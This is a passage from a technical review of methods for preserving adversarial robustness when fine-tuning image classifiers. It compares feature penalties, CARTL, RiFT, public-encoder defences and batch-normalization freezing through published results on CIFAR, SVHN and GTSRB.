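The penalty can also be useful when there is no new task. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust network on clean images from its own training set to try to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

On CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 0.0001 raised clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38%. Robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.95% under PGD-20, but only from 23.16% to 23.40% under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Most of the PGD-20 gain may therefore reflect a weaker attack rather than a more robust model. On CIFAR-10, the same weight raised clean accuracy from 87.25% to 87.81% and left robustness about the same.

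The largest gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.8 points, with a penalty weight of 0.00005. A normally trained network was 19 points more accurate than the robust one, so the method closed about a tenth of the gap. It still requires little extra computation if the network has already been adversarially trained. Such a weak penalty is enough here because the features already suit the classes, so minimising the classification loss changes them little.

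### Comparison with retraining the last layers

Freezing the whole backbone is a weak baseline, since retraining a few of the last blocks usually works better. Chen and colleagues retrained the last four blocks and got 25% robust accuracy and 83% clean accuracy. None of either group's penalty runs in the table reached 19% robust accuracy.

A plausible reason is that the methods allow different parts of the network to change. The last blocks of a CIFAR-100 network arrange the features to separate the 100 old classes, and this arrangement is what a new task most needs to replace. Retraining the last blocks replaces it and leaves the early layers intact, whereas the feature penalty holds the final features in place and allows every earlier layer to change.

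Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on four other transfers, some involving GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They fixed the penalty weight at 0.1, which had given the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Transfer | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Last 6 blocks, clean | Last 6 blocks, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 70.34% | 15.85% | 80.40% | 30.25% |
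| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 85.90% | 6.67% | 92.83% | 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.32% | 4.68% | 94.86% | 11.52% |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 81.80% | 1.08% | 93.91% | 6.08% |

Fine-tuning with the penalty gave lower clean and robust accuracy every time. It also did worst when fine-tuning used 50%, 20% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, again with a weight of 0.1.

The fixed weight probably explains part of this. The 70% clean accuracy on the traffic signs suggests that the penalty held the features too close to the old ones. A smaller weight might have helped, but it is unlikely to have closed the whole gap. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10, no value matched the robust accuracy of retraining a few blocks.

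On the transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the difference between the penalty and the plain baseline could come entirely from batch normalization. An overly strong penalty can't explain it, because clean accuracy was already 94%. In the baseline, Chen and colleagues froze the affine parameters of every batch-normalization layer, and also the running statistics in the frozen blocks. When they retrained the same six blocks without this extra freezing, robust accuracy was only 3.88%, slightly below the 4.68% reached with the penalty. They list frozen affine parameters among the settings for the baseline and for their own method, but not for the penalty.

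That explanation is less convincing for the traffic signs. In a similar transfer from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, the extra freezing raised robust accuracy by about 4 points, while the penalty and the baseline in the table differ by 14 points. These experiments favour retraining the last blocks, but they probably exaggerate its advantage.

### The penalty with adversarial fine-tuning

The tests so far all used clean fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues asked whether the penalty also helps when fine-tuning on adversarial examples. They took a ResNet-50 robustly trained on ImageNet at 4/255, fine-tuned all its weights with PGD-10 at 8/255, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Both terms of their loss use the attacked image, so the penalty compares the original and fine-tuned backbones' features for the same adversarial example.

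Joint training, another method tested, preserves robustness by using source images instead of a penalty on the features. The network trains on adversarial examples from the new task and from selected ImageNet images at the same time, with a separate head for the ImageNet classes. If the shared backbone loses its robustness on ImageNet, the ImageNet part of the loss rises. This method needs access to the pretraining data, and it takes more computation than the feature penalty because it must attack every ImageNet image in the batch.

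On CIFAR-10, neither method exceeded the 89.77% clean accuracy or 48.46% robust accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two constraints may be too strong and interfere with learning the new task. Their search for the best settings gives only limited support to this. They tried penalty weights from 0.00001 to 0.1, the lowest of which is close to no penalty. If strength were the only problem, the weakest penalty should have performed best and roughly matched the baseline. They instead selected 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for Caltech-256.

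Chance may account for some of the difference. When plain adversarial fine-tuning was repeated three times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on Caltech-256. A small loss of robustness in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that the penalty does harm, though the results do show that it gave no large benefit.

A simpler explanation is that the penalty adds less in adversarial fine-tuning, because the classification loss already favours robust features, using images from the new task. In clean fine-tuning, the penalty is the only part of the loss that favours them. The old features may also be poorly suited to attacks of 8/255, since the backbone was trained only against attacks of half that size. No experiment has separated these explanations, because the two groups differed in backbone, dataset, attack budget and type of fine-tuning.

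Fine-tuning on clean images with a penalty takes less compute than adversarial fine-tuning, but it preserves less robustness. Shafahi and colleagues kept less than 19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, compared with 48.46% for adversarial fine-tuning from ImageNet under a stronger attack. Some of that difference comes from the better backbone, but Zhao and Bagchi also wrote in 2025 that high robustness in transfer learning still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning.

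### Other ways to learn from a robust teacher

If the penalty fails because it ties each image to its old features, a looser version might work better. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) instead measures how similar the teacher's features are for each pair of images in a batch, and trains the student to reproduce these similarities. The student can then rotate or rescale all its features without penalty, as long as images that were close together stay close.

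The experiments measured robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, not to adversarial attacks. The ordinary feature penalty beat plain fine-tuning in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. Matching the similarities did better still in all nine, though by only 0.01 points in one. These results support a looser penalty, but corruptions aren't chosen to fool the network, so the advantage may not carry over to attacks.

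The choice of target also matters when training includes attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the student's features for an attacked image with the teacher's features for the clean one. This directly trains the student to undo the effect of the attack, whereas the penalty of Liu and colleagues trains it to reproduce the teacher's response to the attacked image, including any shift the attack causes. De Palma aimed to train networks whose robustness a verifier can prove, and found that the method worked only with a robust teacher. The teacher and student had the same task, so this target remains to be tested in transfer to a new one.

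Most work on robust teachers aims instead to make a small network robust by training it to imitate a large one. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) describes a student that learns from the teacher's penultimate features on clean images alone, much as in the feature penalty. Recent methods usually include attacked images in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, add a second perturbation within the same budget, chosen so that the teacher's loss is no higher than on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's response to both this image and the attacked one. They report better robustness than earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

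A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links this to how often attacks on the student also fool the teacher. On CIFAR-10, students were more robust when this happened more often, and giving more weight to the adversarial examples that fooled both models improved the results. Developers using a robust backbone as the teacher may therefore need to check more than its robust accuracy.

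Another option is to penalise sensitivity to attacks instead of drift from an old network. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) fine-tunes robust networks to resist new types of attack without losing resistance to the old ones. It penalises how far an attack moves the logits, and reports higher robust accuracy with little extra training time across more than 100 combinations of attacks. The task stays the same throughout, but the penalty doesn't depend on the old classes, so it doesn't tie the network to features that a new task may need to change.

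### Attacks built from the public backbone

Staying close to the original backbone can also make a fine-tuned model easier to attack. Many developers fine-tune the same few public models, which an attacker can download even when the finished classifier is private. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, studied an attacker who has the public model's weights but no access to the fine-tuned model. The attacker perturbs an image until one of the public model's penultimate features becomes extremely large, then submits the image to the private classifier.

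Their backbones were ImageNet models with no adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102/255, almost 13 times the usual 8/255. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 over five datasets of dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, so lower is better.

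| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Feature penalty, from pretrained weights | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Feature penalty, from random weights | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from scratch | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Penalising feature drift at several layers gave the best clean accuracy but made the attack more successful on all five datasets. This penalty keeps the classifier especially similar to the attacker's model. Starting from random weights with the same penalty more than halved the attack's success rate. The penalty makes the two networks agree on the training images, but the triangle inequality still allows them to respond differently to perturbed ones.

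Renofeation (retraining with noisy feature distillation) starts from random weights and supplements the feature penalty with dropout and stochastic weight averaging, which combines the weights from many points late in training. Both additions discourage the network from copying the public model too exactly. On four datasets, clean accuracy was close to that of the penalty with pretrained weights. It was about 6 points lower on the dog dataset, which Chin and colleagues suggest is because the dog images are a subset of ImageNet. Renofeation also needs at least 90,000 training iterations instead of 30,000.

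This defence works by making the attacker's copy a poor guide to the private model. The results don't show that it protects against someone who obtains the private model's own gradients, so it isn't a substitute for a robust backbone. They also don't show that a feature penalty is harmful with a robust backbone, since the public model's features would then be harder for an attacker to disturb. White-box tests such as PGD and AutoAttack already assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, who could use any perturbation found on the public backbone at the same budget. A developer can add such perturbations to the white-box test to check that it hasn't missed them.

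## Constraining which weights move and how far

Freezing the early layers of a robust backbone protects them, but clean fine-tuning can still make the retrained layers amplify small feature shifts. A feature penalty doesn't directly prevent this either. Developers can instead constrain the weights, either by capping how much each retrained layer amplifies changes in its input or by retraining only a layer whose weights matter little for robustness.

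### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is the smallest number Λ for which, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le \Lambda\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

A function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is non-expansive, meaning it never moves two inputs further apart. For a linear layer with weight matrix *W*, the constant is the largest singular value σ(*W*), the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max-pooling both have a constant of 1, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes.

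The constants of successive layers multiply because each layer stretches the output of the one before:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le \Lambda_L\,\Lambda_{L-1}\cdots\Lambda_1\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

If one layer can triple a difference and the next can double it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. In the earlier example, a feature shift of 0.1 grew to 1.6 over four layers that each doubled it. With constants of 1.2 it could reach only about 0.21, and with constants of 1 it couldn't grow at all. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound, and the shift grows that much only if it enters each layer in the direction that layer stretches most.

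A small Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a classifier useful. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives the extreme example of a function that returns the same output for every image, which has a constant of 0 but predicts nothing. Shrinking the weights after training doesn't help because, like rescaling the head, it shrinks the score gaps along with the effect of an attack. The limit has to apply during training, when the optimiser can adjust the features to separate the classes more widely.

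*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small networks that had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with constrained weights and one without. The constrained network lost accuracy more gradually as the attack budget grew, and it took larger perturbations to fool.

### The two parts of CARTL

Chen and colleagues apply this idea in CARTL (cooperative adversarially-robust transfer learning). Like ordinary freezing, CARTL keeps the first *L* − *k* layers fixed and trains the last *k* on clean downstream images. It changes both the source training, which produces the robust backbone, and the fine-tuning.

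During source training, feature distance minimization makes the layers that will later be frozen less sensitive to attacks. It adds a term to the adversarial training loss *L*<sub>AT</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AT}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\sum\big\|f^{(1..L-k)}(x)-f^{(1..L-k)}(\tilde{x})\big\|_2$$

Here *x̃* is the attacked version of image *x*, *d* is the number of features at the split, and λ sets the strength of the term. This term compares clean and attacked images in a single network, unlike the feature penalty used in fine-tuning, which compares an old and a new network on the same image. Adversarial training already produces the attacked images, so the main extra computation is running the clean ones through the early layers.

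During fine-tuning, non-expansive fine-tuning limits how much the retrained layers can amplify the remaining shift. It divides each retrained weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a number β between 0 and 1:

$$W_*^{l}=\beta\cdot\frac{W^{l}}{\sigma(W^{l})},\qquad l=L-k+1,\dots,L$$

If a matrix's largest singular value is 5 and β is 0.4, every weight is multiplied by 0.08, which reduces the largest singular value to 0.4.

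Computing σ(*W*) exactly at every training step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by *W* and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that *W* stretches most. They found one round per training step accurate enough, so the constraint adds little computation to clean fine-tuning.

Residual connections need a separate change because a residual block normally adds its input to the output of its layers. Even if those layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can double the difference between two inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore average the block's input and the layers' output, which brings the bound back to 1.

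### Where the constraint is only approximate

For a convolutional layer, Chen and colleagues flatten each filter into a row of a matrix and use the matrix's largest singular value. This can underestimate the layer's true Lipschitz constant, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and each pixel affects several outputs. For example, normalising a single 3×3 filter of nine equal weights with β = 1 makes each weight 1/3. The calculated constant is then 1, but raising every pixel by 1 raises the output by 3.

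Batch normalization also weakens the link to the theory. Shrinking the preceding layer's weights shrinks the running standard deviation that the normalization divides by, which largely cancels the scaling. Chen and colleagues do not describe a separate limit for batch normalization layers.

A small β may help partly because of the residual connections. A smaller β weakens the output of the retrained layers relative to the shortcut, so each block changes the incoming robust features less. No experiment has tested this explanation.

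### How much robustness CARTL keeps

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD-100 at 8/255. They compared plain fine-tuning of the last blocks, the weight constraint alone, and both parts of CARTL together. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Method | 4 blocks retrained | 6 blocks retrained | 8 blocks retrained |
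|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.22% / 25.23% | 86.92% / 25.38% | 90.82% / 18.54% |
| Weight constraint alone | 83.72% / 26.29% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 90.92% / 29.97% |
| Both parts of CARTL | 85.51% / 28.47% | 87.79% / 30.94% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

With eight retrained blocks, the constraint alone raised robust accuracy by more than 11 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but with four blocks it added only 1 point. This fits the idea that the constraint limits amplification, which can build up through more layers when more blocks are retrained. With the constraint, the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack stayed between 31% and 33% instead of dropping to 20%, so retraining more blocks improved clean accuracy without making the correct predictions more fragile.

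Feature distance minimization added 2 to 3 points of robust accuracy with four or six blocks unfrozen, but nothing with eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that this method matters less when fewer layers stay frozen.

CARTL's feature distance minimization requires control of the source training, and the developer has to choose which layers to freeze and which to retrain before that training starts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Someone who downloads a robust backbone can't use feature distance minimization without further adversarial training, but can still apply the weight constraint and try several values of *k*.

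The result depends largely on β. With both parts of CARTL and eight retrained blocks, robust accuracy was 17.62% at β = 1, 21.60% at 0.6 and 29.34% at 0.4, while clean accuracy stayed above 91%. Setting the largest singular value to 1 (β = 1) gave no gain over plain fine-tuning. With four retrained blocks, lowering β from 1 to 0.4 raised robust accuracy only from 25.75% to 28.47%. The best value may be below 0.4, the smallest reported, since robust accuracy was still rising as β fell.

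CARTL also improved robustness in transfers to SVHN's house numbers and GTSRB's traffic signs. These runs retrained the last six blocks.

| Transfer | Plain, clean | Plain, robust | CARTL, clean | CARTL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 92.83% | 17.64% | 93.96% | 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 80.40% | 30.25% | 83.07% | 47.34% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.86% | 11.52% | 94.76% | 21.65% |
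| GTSRB to SVHN | 93.91% | 6.08% | 94.07% | 15.26% |

Robust accuracy rose by 5 to 17 points, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.1. But both parts of CARTL were active here, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain the weight constraint alone would give on an existing backbone. CARTL also beat plain fine-tuning on subsets of CIFAR-10, but it was only slightly more robust when 10% of the training images remained.

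These results come from a single attack, and AutoAttack might find more failures. Even if they hold up, robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10 is well below the 48% that adversarial fine-tuning reached from a robust ImageNet backbone. CARTL is better seen as an improvement on freezing than as a replacement for adversarial training.

### RiFT and the least critical layer

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces RiFT, which starts from an adversarially trained network and tries to recover some of its lost clean accuracy. RiFT chooses which weights to change by measuring how much each layer matters for robustness. The fine-tuning uses only the source dataset, so the paper doesn't test transfer to a new task.

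The score for each layer is its module robust criticality. Let *R*(θ) be the network's loss under attack. The score for layer *i* is the largest increase in that loss that a limited change to the layer's weights can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2\le 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)$$

The weight change is limited to 10% of the length of the layer's weight vector. Computing the score exactly would require a new attack after every weight change, so Zhu and colleagues generate PGD-10 examples once and reuse them. For each layer, they take ten rounds of gradient steps that raise the loss on those examples, keeping all other layers fixed.

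The scores varied widely between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to the least critical layer lowered accuracy on attacked images by 2.86 points. The worst change to one layer in the final stage lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all the network's robustness. Retraining the last layers is still compatible with this result, because the score measures a deliberately harmful change, and clean fine-tuning may move the weights in a much safer direction.

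RiFT next freezes everything except the least critical layer and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs. It then interpolates between the original weights θ<sub>AT</sub> and the fine-tuned weights θ<sub>FT</sub>:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT}+\alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

Zhu and colleagues interpolate between the original weights (α = 0) and the fine-tuned weights (α = 1). They try values of α in steps of 0.05 and keep the one with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original network's. The chosen α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Interpolation limits how far the weights move without a penalty during training, and it lets the developer choose the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by testing after fine-tuning.

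On CIFAR-10, RiFT raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 went from 53.63% to 53.65%. The average gain in clean accuracy across three architectures was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by similar amounts. Networks trained with TRADES gained less, about 0.3 points on both CIFAR datasets.

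Robust accuracy stays stable partly because the selection rule rejects any α that lowers it by more than 0.1 points. The gains in clean accuracy are more informative, though they may be slightly overstated because Zhu and colleagues selected the fine-tuned weights by test accuracy. They also report in the conference version that RiFT remains effective under AutoAttack.

The choice of layer made a small difference in the ResNet-18 experiment:

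| Fine-tuned weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Only fine-tuning the least critical layer preserved the full robust accuracy. The comparison favours that network, though, because its figures match the interpolated result, while the other three networks lost more robustness than the selection rule allows. Even so, fine-tuning the most critical layer reduced robust accuracy by just over 1 point, far less than the 53-point drop that was possible according to its score, and fine-tuning all the layers reduced it by only 1 point. Gentle training on clean, familiar images seems to do little damage to robustness, whereas full fine-tuning on a new task can destroy nearly all of it.

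Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the two, three and five least critical layers together. Compared with fine-tuning a single layer, clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points and robust accuracy fell by more than 1 point. The scores of several layers can't be added together, because each layer's score applies only when all the other layers stay fixed.

Scoring takes fairly little computation compared with adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it needs about 5*n* forward and backward passes for a network with *n* layers, or roughly 90 for 18 layers. Their adversarial training ran for 110 epochs with PGD-10, which is about 1,210 passes per image.

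A developer could use the same scores and interpolation for a new task, but the new head has no original weights to interpolate with. Retraining a single layer may also not be enough for unfamiliar classes.

### Defences for standard public encoders

Gen-AF (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*) does apply layer scores to new tasks, but it starts from standard public encoders trained without labels rather than from a robust backbone. The attacker has the public encoder but doesn't know the downstream task, and uses the encoder to build a single perturbation, with a budget of 10/255, to add to every image. Robust accuracy against this attacker isn't comparable with results from PGD or AutoAttack on the finished classifier.

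Gen-AF first fine-tunes the whole network on adversarial examples. A regularizer keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between the clean versions. The method then scores the layers much as RiFT does, and uses clean images to retrain the 20% of layers least sensitive to weight changes.

The encoder's learning rate was crucial. In one test, the first stage reached 77.84% clean accuracy with a rate of 0.0001 but only 24.51% with 0.01. Changing the pretrained weights too quickly destroyed useful features, even though training included adversarial examples.

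*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) also starts from standard encoders and assumes an attacker who works from the public encoder. The defence fine-tunes two different public encoders on adversarial examples and trains a third encoder on clean local data. Each encoder has its own head, and more confident heads get more weight in the final prediction. A head whose highest class probability is *m* gets a weight of *m*e<sup>3(*m*−0.5)</sup> before normalisation, so a head that is 90% confident counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident.

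The table compares the defences on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using an encoder trained on ImageNet with the self-supervised method SimCLR. The attack is AdvEncoder, which builds its perturbation from the public encoder.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.14% | 46.23% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning with PGD | 22.19% | 19.04% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% |
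| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% |
| Zero-sacrifice defence | 82.07% | 73.26% |

The PGD baseline did worse than no defence, so it was probably badly tuned, which makes Gen-AF look better. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, Gen-AF raised the ImageNet encoder's clean accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69%. Lei and colleagues write that it lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the 81.99% belongs to an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10.

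The "zero-sacrifice" claim holds on average but not for every encoder. With encoders pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose by 0.23 points, but one encoder lost 3.83. Much of the protection comes from combining several networks. In one ablation by Lei and colleagues, using three encoders raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40% before any adversarial fine-tuning, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. An attacker who builds a perturbation from one public encoder has little information about the other two, but an attacker with access to the finished classifier could target all three at once.

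## Handling batch-normalization statistics and parameters

Limits on the weights don't stop fine-tuning from changing the means and standard deviations stored in a ResNet's batch-normalization layers. These statistics change whenever images pass through the network in training mode, so a robust backbone can change even if a developer freezes every weight.

### How a frozen layer can still change

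A batch-normalization layer treats each channel of features separately. It turns an activation *z* into

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here γ and β are the affine parameters, while μ and σ come from the current batch during training and from the running statistics at test time. After each training batch, the layer moves its stored mean a little towards the batch's mean:

$$\mu_{\text{run}}\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu_{\text{run}}+m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

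In training mode, batch normalization updates its running mean and variance after each batch, giving weight *m* to the new batch's statistics and 1 − *m* to the stored values. The momentum *m* is often 0.1. At that rate, the pretraining values make up less than 1% of the running statistics after 44 batches. One epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches at a batch size of 128.

A batch-normalization layer updates its running mean and variance without using gradients, so excluding the layer's parameters from the optimizer doesn't stop the update. The developer has to switch the layer to evaluation mode, in which it normalizes with the stored statistics without changing them.

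Suppose one channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the pretraining images, with γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. The layer turns an activation of 3 into 1.5 × (3 − 1)/2 + 0.5 = 2. On the new images, the channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Once the running statistics match these values, the same activation gives 1.5 × (3 − 2)/0.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, although no weight has changed.

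Changing the statistics also changes the effect of an attack. If a perturbation raises the activation by 0.4, the output rises by 0.3 with the old statistics and by 1.2 with the new ones. The layer multiplies every shift by γ/σ, so it amplifies attacks more in any channel where activations vary less on the new images than on the old ones.

Liu and colleagues froze the weights of a ResNet-50 robustly trained on ImageNet at 4/255, let its running statistics adapt, and trained only a new head. Training the head on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 92.11% clean accuracy but only 0.67% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. Training it on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy to 12.46%, compared with 52.24% for adversarial full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, whose photographs look more like ImageNet's, the head trained on clean images had 21.01% robust accuracy. They had no matching run with fixed statistics,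 so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the statistics and how much from the large attack budget.

### Freezing statistics and affine parameters separately

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last *k* blocks on clean data and independently varied whether the frozen early layers (the extractor) kept their old running statistics and whether the retrained layers kept their old affine parameters. The extractor's affine parameters stayed frozen throughout. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255.

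| Transfer | Neither kept | Extractor statistics kept | Affine parameters kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 6 blocks | 95.29% / 3.88% | 95.24% / 9.22% | 95.16% / 4.90% | 94.86% / 11.52% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 5 blocks | 93.47% / 4.71% | 92.92% / 12.45% | 93.41% / 5.64% | 92.10% / 14.16% |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, 6 blocks | 93.02% / 30.22% | 89.29% / 32.22% | 92.13% / 32.22% | 88.94% / 34.53% |
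| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 8 blocks | 91.17% / 14.36% | 90.86% / 14.89% | 90.70% / 17.41% | 90.84% / 18.54% |

In the transfer to the SVHN house-number dataset with six retrained blocks, keeping the extractor's batch-normalization statistics raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 9.22% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Also freezing the affine parameters of the retrained layers raised robust accuracy to 11.52%.

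In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, keeping the batch-normalization statistics added only half a point. The two datasets contain similar small photographs, so the statistics would probably have changed little anyway. Keeping the affine parameters alone added 3 points.

On GTSRB's traffic signs, keeping the backbone's batch-normalization statistics lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points and raised robust accuracy by only 2. The gain was small partly because the model classified fewer clean images correctly. Among those it did classify correctly, the share that withstood the attack rose from 32% to 36%. But freezing only the affine parameters gave the same robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point, so it is the better choice for this task.

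Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so a gain of half a point means little by itself. But each kind of freezing raised robust accuracy in all eight comparisons available in the table. Freezing the affine parameters never reduced clean accuracy by more than a point, so it is a reasonable default. Whether to keep the extractor's statistics depends more on the task.

Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the old running statistics in the retrained layers, but the network struggled to converge. Retraining changes the activations that reach these layers, so the stored statistics soon stop matching them, and the layers no longer bring the activations back to a standard scale. Ha, Jeong and Lee (2024) warn in *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning* that fixed statistics can make gradients explode unless the learning rate is very small. Chen and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, which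 is large for fine-tuning.

### Matching the statistics to the rest of the network

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* gives reason to doubt that a robust network's statistics themselves store robustness, though these results might suggest they do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 jointly on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with a separate set of batch-normalization layers for each, and then swapped parts of the two sets at test time.

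Zhang and colleagues tested a network with separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images. With the adversarial layers, it reached 51.33% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. When they replaced only the running statistics with those of the clean layers, robust accuracy fell to 17.1%. But those statistics had been computed with the clean layers' γ and β. When they recomputed the statistics from clean images using the adversarial layers' γ and β, robust accuracy returned to 51.75%. With the clean layers' γ and β, it was zero whichever statistics they used.

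Batch-normalization statistics can come from clean images as long as they fit the parameters around them. This matters because clean fine-tuning replaces statistics gathered mostly from attacked images with statistics from clean ones. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reported that the two kinds of image produce very different running statistics, but Zhang and colleagues traced most of that difference to the different γ and β in the separate layers used for clean and attacked images. The larger problem for transfer is probably the change of dataset, which can alter σ a great deal while γ and the later weights remain fitted to its old value.

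Ha and colleagues offer a way to adopt new statistics without changing what the network computes. Before fine-tuning, they pass the new training images through the network once to measure the new mean and standard deviation of each channel. They then rewrite the affine parameters to compensate:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}}=\gamma_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}},\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}+\gamma_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}$$

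In the earlier example, γ becomes 0.375 and β becomes 1.25. An activation of 3 gives 0.375 × (3 − 2)/0.5 + 1.25 = 2, as it did before the statistics changed, and a shift of 0.4 again moves the output by 0.3. Fine-tuning can then use ordinary batch statistics, which start close to the stored ones.

On a dataset of satellite images, this conversion, combined with a separately tuned learning rate for the head, kept the weights and features closer to their starting values than plain fine-tuning did. Ha and colleagues studied natural changes of image type and did not use adversarially trained backbones. For a robust backbone, the conversion is guaranteed to preserve the original function only at the start of fine-tuning, and clean training can still erode it afterwards.

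### How TWINS works

TWINS (short for two-wing normalization) applies the idea of keeping old statistics to adversarial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues designed it after the feature penalty and joint training had failed to improve on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. It retrains every layer but avoids the convergence problem by using the old statistics for only half of each batch:

1. Start with two copies of the robust backbone, called the Frozen Net and the Adaptive Net. They share their weights, so there is only one set to train, but they normalise differently.
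2. For each batch of 128 images, create adversarial examples by running PGD-10 against the Adaptive Net.
3. Send half of the examples through the Adaptive Net, which normalises them with their own mean and standard deviation and updates its running statistics. Send the other half through the Frozen Net, which normalises them with the statistics from pretraining.
4. Add the two losses and use the total to update the shared weights.
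5. After training, discard the Frozen Net and classify new images with the Adaptive Net alone.

For a batch of *B* images, with *g*<sub>*a*</sub> for the Adaptive Net's features and *g*<sub>*f*</sub> for the Frozen Net's, the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B/2}L\big(W g_a(\tilde{x}_j),\,y_j\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}L\big(W g_f(\tilde{x}_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The weight λ sets the influence of the frozen branch. That branch's loss rises if the shared weights change so much that the activations no longer fit the old statistics. This constrains the weights loosely, since unlike the feature penalty, it doesn't require any particular image to keep its old features.

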